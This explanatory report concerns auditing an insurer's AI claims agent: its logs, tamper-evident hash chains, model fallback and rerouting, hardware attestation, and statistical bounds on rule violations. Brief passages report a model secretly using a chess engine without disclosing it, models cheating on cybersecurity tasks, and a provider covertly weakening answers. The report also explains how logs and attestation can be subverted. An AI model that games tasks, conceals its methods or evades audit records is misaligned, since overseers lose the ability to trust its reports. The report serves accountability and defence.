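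If the policyholder complains 45 days after receiving the email, a copy kept for 30 days will no longer exist. Turning retention on when the complaint arrives won't recover it, because Anthropic applies the change only to later requests. Even if the complaint arrives on the second day, the provider may not hand over its copy. The insurer should save every request and response itself, for at least as long as complaints usually take to arrive and for any legally required minimum period.

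Zero retention makes this duty stricter, because the insurer's log is then the only one. It can also improve that log, because OpenAI turns off stored responses even when a request enables them, so the harness has to resend the history and can record it in full. Most services that take over the whole loop are ineligible for zero retention. Privacy and auditability often conflict, but here both are reasons for the insurer to run the loop itself.

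Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block features that the arrangement doesn't cover, and data from those features follows separate retention rules. A developer who adds code execution to the insurer's claims agent could leave customers' data in a container for a month while the compliance team believes that Anthropic stores nothing.

If the insurer buys the model through a cloud company, it also has to check that company's documentation. Anthropic says data retained on Amazon Bedrock stays within the cloud provider's environment. But AWS requires customers who want such models to choose a setting that authorises AWS to retain data and share it with the model's provider. The insurer would have to ask AWS what it actually shares.

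### What each entry should contain

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for each action. The insurer could fill in all of them from its own harness.

| Field | Contents for the claims email |
|---|---|
| Intent | The tool call that the model proposed, with the address and text |
| Policy evaluation | The checks that ran on the draft, their verdicts and the version of the rules |
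| Human approval | Who approved it, when, and what the screen showed them |
| Execution | The exact message that the harness gave to the mail server |
| Effects | The mail server's confirmation or error |
| Context provenance | The sources used, including the query's results, and whether the system was live or a test |
| Code provenance | The versions of the harness and its tools |
| Delegation provenance | Any agent that passed on the task, and the authority it passed on |

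Recording both the action the model proposed and the action that was carried out helps show whether the model or the insurer's own code caused an error. If the model proposed the right email address but the mail server received the wrong one, the fault lies in the insurer's code.

Bindschaedler and colleagues record a hash of each source, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the content does. A hash can confirm that a set of rows is the one the agent used, but it can't be used to rebuild the rows. The database may have changed by the time anyone investigates, so the insurer should also keep the rows.

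For a hosted model, the insurer should also record the request's identifier, any information in the response about the model that produced it, and any encrypted blocks. The insurer can't read these blocks but may need them to resend the conversation unchanged.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's raw reasoning because its form varies between providers and versions, it may contain confidential material, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. Bengio and colleagues disagree, and say an agent's developer should capture reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. This is mostly impractical on a hosted API, because the insurer receives only a summary. Storing the summary still takes little effort, provided the log labels it as a summary.

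An agent's behaviour also depends on decisions that people made weeks earlier. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes logging these decisions in the same sequence as technical events. Its schema gives each event an identifier, a time, an actor and a type, and links it to a particular model and deployment. One type records configuration changes, such as a new prompt template. Others record approvals and waivers of normal safeguards, along with who was responsible and why. If the insurer's engineers had reworded the agent's instructions the day before the email, an investigator would find the change in the log.

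### Who should build the log, and in what format

In the *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio and colleagues split the work of logging between the agent's developer and its deployer. The developer builds the logging system, which should capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes. The developer also gives users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. The deployer adapts the logging to its own setting, protects the logs from tampering and sets up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever operates the software that coordinates them must keep their records coherent.

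The insurer has both roles because it built its own agent. If it had bought one from a platform, it could configure only the logging that the platform had built. The guidance on auditability assigns no duty to the company that trains the model, although under the guidance on agents' identity such companies should signal material changes to their models. Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore have logging duties only if it also supplied the harness. The AI Act's logging rules leave the same gap.

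OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, is an obvious candidate for a shared format. It represents a run as a trace made up of spans, each covering one operation, such as a model request or a database query. Anthropic offers an OpenTelemetry export in beta, which could help customers combine its spans with their own.

Traces in a shared format can still be incomplete. Grafana Labs' observability product, which records agents' activity, leaves prompts, tool calls and tool results from coding agents on the user's machine unless the user opts in to sending them. That default is sensible for privacy, but traces recorded this way would show that a query ran without showing what it returned. Nian and colleagues found that current traces rarely mark retries, fallbacks and approvals as distinct phases. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that tracing tools are built for an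 operator who wants to find faults, not one who might rewrite the log. They also mention an agent audit format with built-in tamper evidence, but it is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, and the draft includes no evaluation.

### Measuring whether the record is good enough

Nian and colleagues turn each of their five audit questions into something an organisation can measure. Suppose that last month the insurer's agent took 1,000 actions relevant to the insurer's rules, including queries, emails and requests for approval, and that 960 of them appear in the log. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that left any trace:

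ACR = 960 / 1,000 = 0.96

The insurer cannot get the 1,000 from the agent's log, because the log omits any actions the harness failed to record. It would need an independent count, perhaps from the mail server and the database, which keep their own logs. Comparing those logs with the agent's every day would also reveal any way the agent acts without the harness recording it.

Coverage is easy to achieve with poor entries, so a second metric, record fidelity, measures how complete they are. For each logged action, it takes the share of necessary fields that the log preserves, then averages those shares. Say that 560 entries are complete and the other 400 are database queries with three of their five necessary fields, because the log omits the query's arguments and results:

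RF = (560 × 1 + 400 × 3/5) / 960 ≈ 0.83

Every query entry is useless for the policyholder's complaint, yet overall fidelity is a respectable 0.83. The insurer should calculate fidelity separately for each type of action.

Two more metrics concern the phases of a run. Suppose the run behind the email had five phases of one step each (a lookup, a draft that a check blocked, a second draft, an approval and the sending). If the log contains only the lookup and the sending, lifecycle phase coverage is 2/5, or 0.4, and the gap burden is three steps. Gap burden is useful because a missing phase could have lasted one step or a thousand. An auditor can't tell from either metric whether an approval never happened or went unrecorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary.

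Then there are the rules. Say the insurer has ten that a program can check. Three depend on the approver's identity, for which the log has no field. The structural policy decidability rate is the share of rules that the record can settle:

SPDR = 7 / 10 = 0.7

If the insurer found and logged the 40 missing actions, coverage would rise to 1.00, but decidability would stay at 0.7. To raise decidability to 1.0, the insurer would have to record the approver's identity, and this would raise it only for later runs.

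Decidability is worth little unless coverage is close to complete, because checking a decidable rule against an incomplete record can give the wrong answer. For example, the record might contain every field needed to check that no email included a stranger's data, yet show perfect compliance only because the one offending email was among the 40 that the harness failed to log.

The last of these measures concerns responsibility for an action. The chain for the email runs from the mail tool to the agent to the claims handler who asked for it. Many systems log such actions under the agent's own account and omit the handler, so an auditor could recover only two of the three links. Attribution completeness counts only actions with a full chain, so it would exclude the email. Average chain depth would count the two recovered links. Using both measures therefore distinguishes a log that always omits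 the last link from one that records no chains.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when these measures and the strength of the log's protection pass thresholds the organisation sets. They give no guidance on choosing those thresholds. For an agent that handles health data, the insurer could reasonably demand full coverage of outgoing emails and tolerate gaps in less sensitive lookups.

In the case of the policyholder's complaint, a log with these gaps would show what the email said, but not where the other customer's data came from or whether an authorised person approved it.

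### Making alterations visible

All of this depends on a log that nobody has altered. Nian and colleagues grade protection against tampering on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without detection. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but the entries aren't cryptographically linked. Level 2 links them with hashes, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

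Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source logger that shows how the links work. It uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns any amount of data into a 256-bit hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. For the claims email, the procedure would go like this:

1. The harness writes the entry for the database query. As there is no earlier entry, it adds the fixed word "GENESIS", hashes the two together and stores the result, h₁.
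2. It writes the entry for the approval, adds h₁, hashes them together and stores h₂.
3. It writes the entry for the email, adds h₂, hashes them together and stores h₃.

The hash of each entry is hᵢ = SHA-256(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁), where eᵢ is the text of the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry, and ‖ means "joined to". To check the log, an auditor repeats the calculation from the first entry and compares each result with the stored hash. The entries must have exactly the same bytes each time, so Bindschaedler and colleagues use a format with a fixed order of fields.

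Now suppose an administrator changes the approver's name. The approval's entry no longer matches h₂. If the administrator replaces h₂ as well, the new value will not match the copy of h₂ stored with the email. But the administrator can recalculate every hash from there to the end of the log, which produces a false log that passes the check.

Only someone who holds a later hash from the original log can expose that rewrite. Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested simpler tampering at ten positions in a synthetic log of 10,000 events. Hash links alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the positions, but not at the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. Forks, in which someone keeps two versions of history that are each consistent, were exposed only by hashes published outside the system.

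The harness can sign a log entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. Nian and colleagues say that this lets a third party verify the log without relying on the system that made it. That claim is too strong if the insurer controls the key, because the insurer could rewrite the log and sign it again. The signature would prove only that the log came from the insurer, which the policyholder already accepts.

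The insurer should therefore keep the signing key away from the people who administer the log, and regularly give a recent hash to an outsider, which it can do without revealing any customer's data. A timestamping authority, which signs a hash along with the time of receipt, would probably satisfy a regulator. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a public blockchain, which they estimate costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on one of the cheaper networks. They recommend blockchain publication for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral third party. For internal audits, they consider hash links and write-once storage sufficient.

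An auditor investigating one complaint should not have to read every other customer's emails. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by grouping entries into batches and calculating one hash for each batch with a Merkle tree. The system hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. To prove that one email belongs to a batch of 100 entries, the insurer needs to reveal only that entry and about seven hashes.

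They also encrypt each entry's contents separately and store them apart from the hashes, so the insurer can give an auditor the key to a single event. Destroying the keys might erase a customer's data without breaking the chain. It is uncertain whether that would satisfy the GDPR, and Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that it would. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a wider conflict between keeping full records and the GDPR's principle of collecting no more data than necessary, but do not resolve it.

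Signing a log does not prove that nobody changed it before it was signed, so the protection has to start when the harness writes each entry. Even then, an intact chain gives no evidence about actions that the harness never recorded.

### Checking actions first, or recovering them later

The best moment to record an action is just before it happens, when the harness has the full tool call and can still stop it. Nian and colleagues tested this with Aegis, a program that some of them developed. Aegis intercepts each tool call, checks it against the organisation's rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for human review. It writes a signed, hash-linked log entry for every decision.

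Across 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. A model usually takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay. These results support the claim that good logging need not slow an agent down, although they do not include the time a claims handler spends deciding whether to approve an email.

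The evidence that Aegis makes the right decisions is weaker. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set its developers curated, and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Attackers who knew its rules might get past it. Its records also identify the immediate executor of an action more reliably than the whole chain of delegation behind it.

To show how rarely existing agents meet even basic requirements, Nian and colleagues used another of their tools to scan the code of six open-source agent projects. The scanner reported 617 security findings and rated 44% of them critical. In 64% of cases, the problem was an agent tool that accepts input from the model without validating it, such as an email function that would send to any address.

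These are security weaknesses rather than failures of logging, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that an insecure system cannot produce trustworthy records. That is true if an attacker can reach the log, but an insecure email function can still be logged well. The count of 617 may also be inflated. When they ran a later version of the tool on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, the tool automatically classified about 90% of its 680 raw findings as likely false positives. The original scan also included no commercial agents, so it provides little evidence about how well insurers keep their logs.

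In their last set of experiments, the researchers tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. The method hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words as the text is generated. An auditor with the right keys can later estimate which of several agents wrote each passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. After the researchers removed all identifying information from the text, accuracy fell to 21–24%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives.

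The insurer could not use this method without the provider's help, because it has to influence how the model samples each word, and on a hosted API that happens on the provider's servers. Even with that help, the pattern could at best show which agent wrote the sentence about the other customer. It would not recover the query, the rows or the name of the person who approved the email.

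## Establishing which model answered each request

Each request names a model, but the harness has to determine from the response which model answered. A provider can point a name at a newer model, send a request to a different model after a safety check, or weaken a model's answers without changing its name. Between them, the three largest providers did all of these in 2026.

The insurer needs to know which model wrote the email before it can investigate the policyholder's complaint. If its log lists Claude Fable but Claude Opus wrote the email, any tests it runs on Fable will be on the wrong model.

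### Names that move

A snapshot is a fixed, named version of a model, while an alias is a name that the provider can point to newer versions. For example, `gpt-5-2025-08-07` is a snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-5, and `gemini-flash-latest` is an alias for Google's current Flash model.

That alias moved at least three times in 2026. Google pointed it at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. According to a customer's post on Google's developer forum, *Prepaid credits depleted ~10x faster than expected*, it moved again around 21 July, the day Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash. The customer had been sending short classification requests that each needed about 50 tokens of output. The customer reported that the new model cost roughly five times as much per token and reasoned before answering by default, so some requests used thousands of tokens.

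The insurer should therefore name a snapshot in every request, a practice engineers call pinning. A date in a model's name suggests that it is a snapshot but doesn't guarantee it. In 2025 Google redirected requests for `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` to a version dated 6 May, and a developer complained in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* that Google hadn't announced the change beforehand. This was a preview model, and providers promise less for those. Anthropic has since dropped dates from the names of its newer models, so an engineer has to look up whether `claude-opus-5-5` is fixed.

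### Notice and retirement

Providers retire snapshots to free computing capacity for newer models. They have different rules on notice and handle requests for retired models differently.

| Service | Minimum notice | Recent examples | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5: six months; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: three months | Fail |
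| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days | Fail with a 404 error |
| Google's Gemini API | No general minimum in the release notes | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days; Gemini 4 Argon: 14 days | Often go to a newer model |
| Google Cloud | Google announces the date after it releases the next stable version | Gemini 2.5 Pro: not before 16 October 2026 | Typically fail with a 404 error |

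OpenAI reserves the right to retire models on shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 without stating a reason, although neither looks like a specialised variant or a preview. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that Amazon Bedrock and Google's service for Claude set their own retirement dates, and that customers on cloud platforms may not be notified by email.

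The insurer cannot rerun a request on a model that the provider has retired. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, after 61 days' notice. If that model wrote the email on 20 November and the policyholder complained in December, the complaint came too late for a rerun. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its old models and hopes to make them available again, but has set no date. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but the customer would need to know in advance which model it will need.

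A failed request stops the agent but makes the problem obvious. Google often keeps the agent running by redirecting requests to a different model. On 8 October, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, released eight weeks earlier, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Argon came out on 13 October as Google's most capable model, and requests for it will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects vendors' announcements. The insurer's code would still contain the old name, and so would its log if the harness recorded only the request. If the agent handles customers' data, an outage is easier to explain to a regulator than a model change the insurer didn't notice.

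### What a fixed name leaves open

Pinning a model version fixes the model's weights, as long as the provider keeps its promise not to change them. The provider can still change several other things that affect the answer without changing the version name.

Safety classifiers, which are separate automated checks on the model's inputs and outputs, are the clearest case. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* records that the company updated Fable's biology classifier on 6 August 2026, first on its own platform and later on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. For a while, the same request to the same named model could be checked by a different classifier depending on where the insurer bought access.

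The provider can also edit the hidden instructions it adds to the prompt, or change the serving software that runs the model, and faults in that software can degrade answers. It now largely controls the randomness of the output too. Customers used to control this through settings such as temperature, which governs how often the model picks a less likely word, but Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 rejects those settings.

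The same name may also refer to different models for different customers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns users of its restricted cybersecurity models that the model an alias points to can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved for them.

### How Anthropic's fallback works

Suppose the insurer also sells cover against cyberattacks, and a claim arrives with a forensic report that includes some of the attacker's code. The claims handler asks the agent, which runs on Claude Fable 5.1, to summarise the report. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so the report could trigger the classifier for offensive cybersecurity even though the handler's request is innocent.

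According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the harness then receives a response with HTTP status 200, the code for success. The response's `stop_reason` is `refusal`, and another field gives the category, here `cyber`. There may be no other content. If the refusal comes partway through an answer, Anthropic tells developers to discard the incomplete text.

The API doesn't send the request to another model unless the insurer has switched on fallback. Anthropic's own apps switch models by default, so an engineer who tried the report in the chat app might wrongly expect the API to do the same.

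The harness turns on fallback by adding a `fallbacks` setting to each request. The setting can list up to three models to try in order, or it can be `default`, which leaves the choice to Anthropic. At present, blocked cybersecurity requests to Fable go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model through its API, and it may revise its recommendations. An insurer that wants to test every model its agent might use should list the models itself.

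Only a classifier's refusal triggers the fallback. If Fable is overloaded, the harness gets an ordinary error. If the fallback model is overloaded, the harness gets the original refusal, with the name of a model to try later.

When Opus 4.8 does answer, the response contains the evidence in three places:

- The `model` field has the name of the model that produced the returned message.
- A `fallback` block in the content marks the handover from one model to the other and gives the category of the refusal.
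- The `usage.iterations` list has an entry for every attempt, and labels the fallback model's entry `fallback_message`.

The `fallback` block is the easiest of these to spot, but it is sometimes missing. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, Anthropic sends later turns straight to the model that answered, provided those requests also have fallback switched on, which it calls sticky routing. No model refuses those later turns, so there is no handover for the block to mark.

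If the handler next asked for a reply to the customer, Opus 4.8 would write the email, and its content would not show that the insurer had requested Fable. The `model` field and `usage.iterations` would still be correct. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide Anthropic published with Fable 5, recommends `usage.iterations` as the reliable check and warns that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong. Sticky routing is best-effort, so a long conversation could move back to Fable without warning.

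Harnesses that receive an answer piece by piece can also log the wrong model, because the first piece contains only the name of the model that began the answer. If a classifier stops Fable halfway through, Opus 4.8 continues from the text already sent, and the customer could get an email written partly by each model. A log that takes the model's name from the first piece will attribute the whole email to Fable. The `fallback` block in the middle of the answer and the usage record at the end correctly show which models wrote it.

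### Why error monitoring misses refusals

Suppose the insurer's agents send 10,000 requests in a day. The API returns an HTTP error for 40 of them. Classifiers stop another 120. A fallback model answers 110 of those, and the other ten end in a refusal. A dashboard that counts only HTTP errors would show a 99.6% success rate and no refusals. Its successes would include the ten refused requests and the 110 answered by a model that the insurer may never have tested.

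Anthropic advises customers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to raise an alert on the gap between them. With 120 refusals and 110 fallback answers, the gap is 10. Sticky routing can make this figure misleading. If 15 later turns go straight to the fallback model, the fallback count rises to 125 while the refusal count stays at 120. The gap becomes −5, which hides the ten unanswered requests. It is safer to count the responses that end in `refusal` directly and to count sticky turns separately.

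Some refusals are even harder to find. Anthropic marks a refused request in a batch as `succeeded`. The fallback setting doesn't carry over to requests that a tool or sub-agent makes itself. The insurer's main agent could finish its task after a sub-agent's search ended in a refusal, leaving the missing information out of the email.

Refusals can also distort tests. Inspect is a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that a refused task typically scores zero, which looks the same as a genuine failure. Testers can set Inspect to raise an error instead, and Inspect logs both the requested model and the one that answered.

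### What to log

For each request, the insurer needs enough information to establish which model it asked for, which models were tried, and which one produced the text.

| Record | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The model named in the request, and any fallback settings | What the insurer asked for |
| The `model` field in the response | Which model produced the returned message, according to the provider |
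| The `stop_reason` and the category of any refusal | Whether a classifier stopped the request, and on what grounds |
| Every `fallback` block, in its original position | Where one model's text ends and another's begins |
| The complete `usage.iterations` list | Every model that tried, including on sticky turns |
| The time, the platform, the API version and the request's identifier | Which classifiers and defaults applied, if the provider can look them up |
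| HTTP errors and their codes | Requests that the provider blocked outright or could not serve |

These names are Anthropic's, and other providers arrange the same information differently. The simplest policy is to store the whole response, because code that saves only selected fields will miss any added after it was written, and Anthropic has added to this list since June.

Anthropic's console also lets customers export their usage by model and by API key, the credential that each application uses to connect. The insurer could compare that export with its own log every month. If a model appeared in the export but not in the log, some part of the insurer's software would be making requests without recording them.

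### OpenAI's rerouting

In February 2026, OpenAI started rerouting requests over cybersecurity concerns. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity work. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, but acknowledged that it might also affect legitimate security work and even work unrelated to security.

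At first, users could easily miss the switch because only an early test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a notice. OpenAI promised notices in its other products within days. The API request logs, however, recorded which model responded. The checks applied to whole accounts, but OpenAI planned to apply most of them to individual requests instead.

OpenAI's current API practice is harsher and easier to audit. When suspicious cyber activity passes a threshold, OpenAI suspends access to the model and returns a `cyber_policy` error, which ordinary error monitoring would catch. For customers with zero data retention, it can also block single requests, sometimes partway through an answer. If the insurer has not given each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, so one handler's odd requests could stop the claims agent for everyone.

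Some GPT-5.6 models run extra checks that delay an answer and may then withhold it. OpenAI offers Codex users a retry with a faster, less capable model, and says this control will not switch models silently. That assurance covers only one control in one product, so the insurer should still log the model named in every response.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Careful logging would record every switch described so far. But in June 2026, Anthropic released a model with a safeguard it had designed to be invisible to users.

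Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, which reports the model's test results and safeguards. One paragraph covered requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. When Anthropic's safeguards detected such a request, Fable would still respond, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". According to the card, this was "not visible to the user", Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. By contrast, Anthropic openly sent blocked requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model.

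Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its commercial terms restrict using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic argued that building the restriction into the safeguards avoided helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would widen the gap in power between them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" supported the view that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about scientists whose work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease involves building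 AI.

Most of the objections were about who gets to do AI research. The one that matters for an audit is that a customer who received a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had held it back.

Anthropic reversed the policy by the next day, saying in a press statement, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its fuller explanation to developers that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. Anthropic said that invisible safeguards can be narrower, which had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. Starting that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after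 the change.

The restriction itself remains, though Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it. It now has its own refusal category, `frontier_llm`, which was not among the three that Bricken and colleagues listed on the day of release.

The insurer's claims agent would almost never have triggered this safeguard. If it had, Fable 5 would presumably have written the weakened answers itself, so the log's `model` field would have been accurate and `usage.iterations` would have shown a single ordinary attempt. The only public evidence of the safeguard was a paragraph in the system card. The insurer should therefore keep a dated copy of the system card for every model it uses, and someone should read the section on safeguards before the agent goes live.

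### An unsigned statement

The `model` field is text that the provider writes. While the connection is open, the harness can use encryption to verify that the text comes from the provider's server. After the connection closes, the insurer has only a line in its own log, which it could have written itself.

The policyholder's lawyer might doubt that the provider sent that response. The provider could settle this by adding a digital signature that covers the request, the response and the model's name, which takes very little computation. The lawyer might instead doubt that the provider's statement is true. A signature would not help there, because the provider could sign an incorrect statement.

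A provider is unlikely to lie outright about which model it used, because doing so would risk its contracts with thousands of customers. The Fable 5 episode is a better guide to what can go wrong, because the model name was probably right but the answers still changed. Statistical tests of a model's answers can give the insurer some independent evidence, and two technical methods could give it more.

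### Attested hardware

The first method relies on processors that encrypt their memory while they work, so that even the owner of the server cannot read or alter what is running. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all make such chips. They can also produce a signed report on the software they are running, which is called an attestation. For a hosted model, it could work like this:

1. When the server starts, its processor hashes the software that it loads. That software then hashes the model's weights.
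2. The insurer's harness sends a random number. The processor signs that number and the hashes with a key that the chipmaker built in. The random number stops the provider from sending an old report.
3. The harness checks the signature and compares the hashes with those that the provider has published for the model.
4. The harness opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected memory, so the answers can come only from the software in the report.

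The weights stay secret because nobody can work them out from a hash. If the insurer kept each report with the email it relates to, the insurer could show whether the model had changed between two dates. It could do the same for the classifiers and hidden instructions if the provider included them in the measured software. But the insurer would learn only that they were identical, not what they do. Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have passed such a check if it was part of the published version.

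The method slows the model only slightly. Phala Network, which sells this kind of service, measured slowdowns below 7% for typical language model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips. The larger burden for a provider is probably administrative, since it would have to publish new hashes every time it changed its serving software. The method also depends on the chips resisting tampering by their owner, here the provider or its cloud partner. In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which cheap equipment attached to a server's memory could extract attestation keys from Intel machines.

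### Verifiable inference

The second method relies on a mathematical proof instead of trust in the chip. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. Along with an answer, the provider computes a proof that those weights, applied to this request, produce this output. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

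Generating the proof takes the most computation. zkLLM, a research system from 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, and frontier models are much larger. That is too long for a claims handler to wait for each email. But a provider could in principle generate a proof for a single disputed email later, after a complaint, if it still had the weights and a record of the random choices made during generation.

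Another way to save money is to check a random sample. IMMACULATE, the auditing proposal mentioned earlier, takes this approach and reports a loss of less than 1% in the number of requests a server can handle. If the provider departs from the promised model on a share p of requests, and an auditor checks k requests at random, the chance of catching at least one departure is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If departures occur on 1% of requests, 300 checks would catch at least one about 95% of the time. At 0.03%, the share Anthropic gave for Fable 5, that chance falls to about 9%, and the auditor would need roughly 10,000 checks to reach 95%. Sampling also can't establish which model wrote the policyholder's email unless that request is in the sample.

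No frontier provider appears to offer either method to customers of its ordinary API. Anthropic published a design for running models on attested machines in 2025, but the design was mainly meant to protect users' data and Anthropic's own weights. Apple has gone further with Private Cloud Compute, the servers behind some of the AI features on its devices. It publishes the software those servers run, and each device checks a server's attestation before sending it any data. The insurer would be asking for less if it requested signed responses, since they need neither special chips nor new cryptography.

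## Measuring how often the agent breaks its rules

Once the insurer knows which model its agent runs on, it can test the whole agent before customers depend on it. One clean demonstration is weak evidence, because the agent might handle a claim correctly once and leak another customer's data on the next run of the same claim. The insurer needs to estimate how often the agent breaks its rules, with a range that shows how uncertain the estimate is.

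### Turning a rule into a scenario

A scenario is a task that gives the agent a realistic opportunity to break a particular rule. Suppose the rule is that no email may contain data about anyone but the addressee. The engineers could recreate the car accident case, in which the query correctly returns rows for two customers, and ask the agent to email one of them an update. In another version, the claims handler could ask the agent to pass on the other driver's phone number. To test the rule that a person must approve such emails, the engineers could make the approval system time out and see whether the agent waits or sends the email anyway.

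The agent should run with the same harness, instructions, tools and model snapshot as in production, but in a copy of the workplace with a database of invented customers and a mail server that delivers nothing. Testing the model alone would miss faults that arise between the model and its tools, such as a query that returns everyone with the same surname. If the insurer has switched on fallback, each fallback model needs its own test runs, because it will write some of the real emails.

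Some tests, such as ORGWorld, simulate much more of a workplace. It puts agents through nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and organisational rules apply. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. The insurer can start with a smaller test, but it should include some long conversations, because short ones end before the provider compresses the history.

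The insurer also has to define a violation before it runs any tests. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an experiment that asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess against a strong program as a test of its "ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang then defined ability as the model's own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five games. Hoang suspects that the original instruction was ambiguous. Astra's failure to disclose the engine counts against that reading, but an insurer whose rule says "avoid unnecessary personal data" would face the same dispute over every result.

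For each run, the engineers should record whether the model proposed a violation, whether the harness stopped it, and whether the agent finished the task. They need to track both violations and task completion because an agent can avoid violations by refusing every request, or finish tasks by breaking the rules. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, studied 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that under ordinary instructions they passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating.

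### What a clean test proves

Suppose the agent completes 300 independent runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, as with random checks of the provider's model. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent breaks no rules in 300 test runs, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is about 1%. An agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of finishing the test without a violation. If the deployed agent handles 10,000 tasks a month, a clean test result is still compatible with about 100 violations a month.

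| Clean independent runs | 95% upper bound | Violations a month at that rate, in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single violation in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. If the insurer then fixes the fault and runs the test again, it should report both results, even if the second is clean. The second test should use new scenarios, because the engineers may have fixed only the case they saw.

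The same formula shows how many runs it takes to find a known kind of fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the insurer needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, a team needs about 72 runs if the fault occurs in 4.1% of runs, and about 373 if it occurs in 0.8%. A team that tries an agent 20 times before release would miss the rarer fault about 85% of the time.

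Few teams will want to do 3,000 runs for every rule. They can do fewer by concentrating on situations in which a violation is plausible. Suppose 2% of the insurer's emails concern claims with more than one customer. Sixty clean runs on such claims give an upper bound of about 5% on their violation rate, and 5% of 2% is 0.1% of all emails. The 0.1% bound holds only if the agent never leaks data in the other 98%, so the insurer should also test some ordinary claims.

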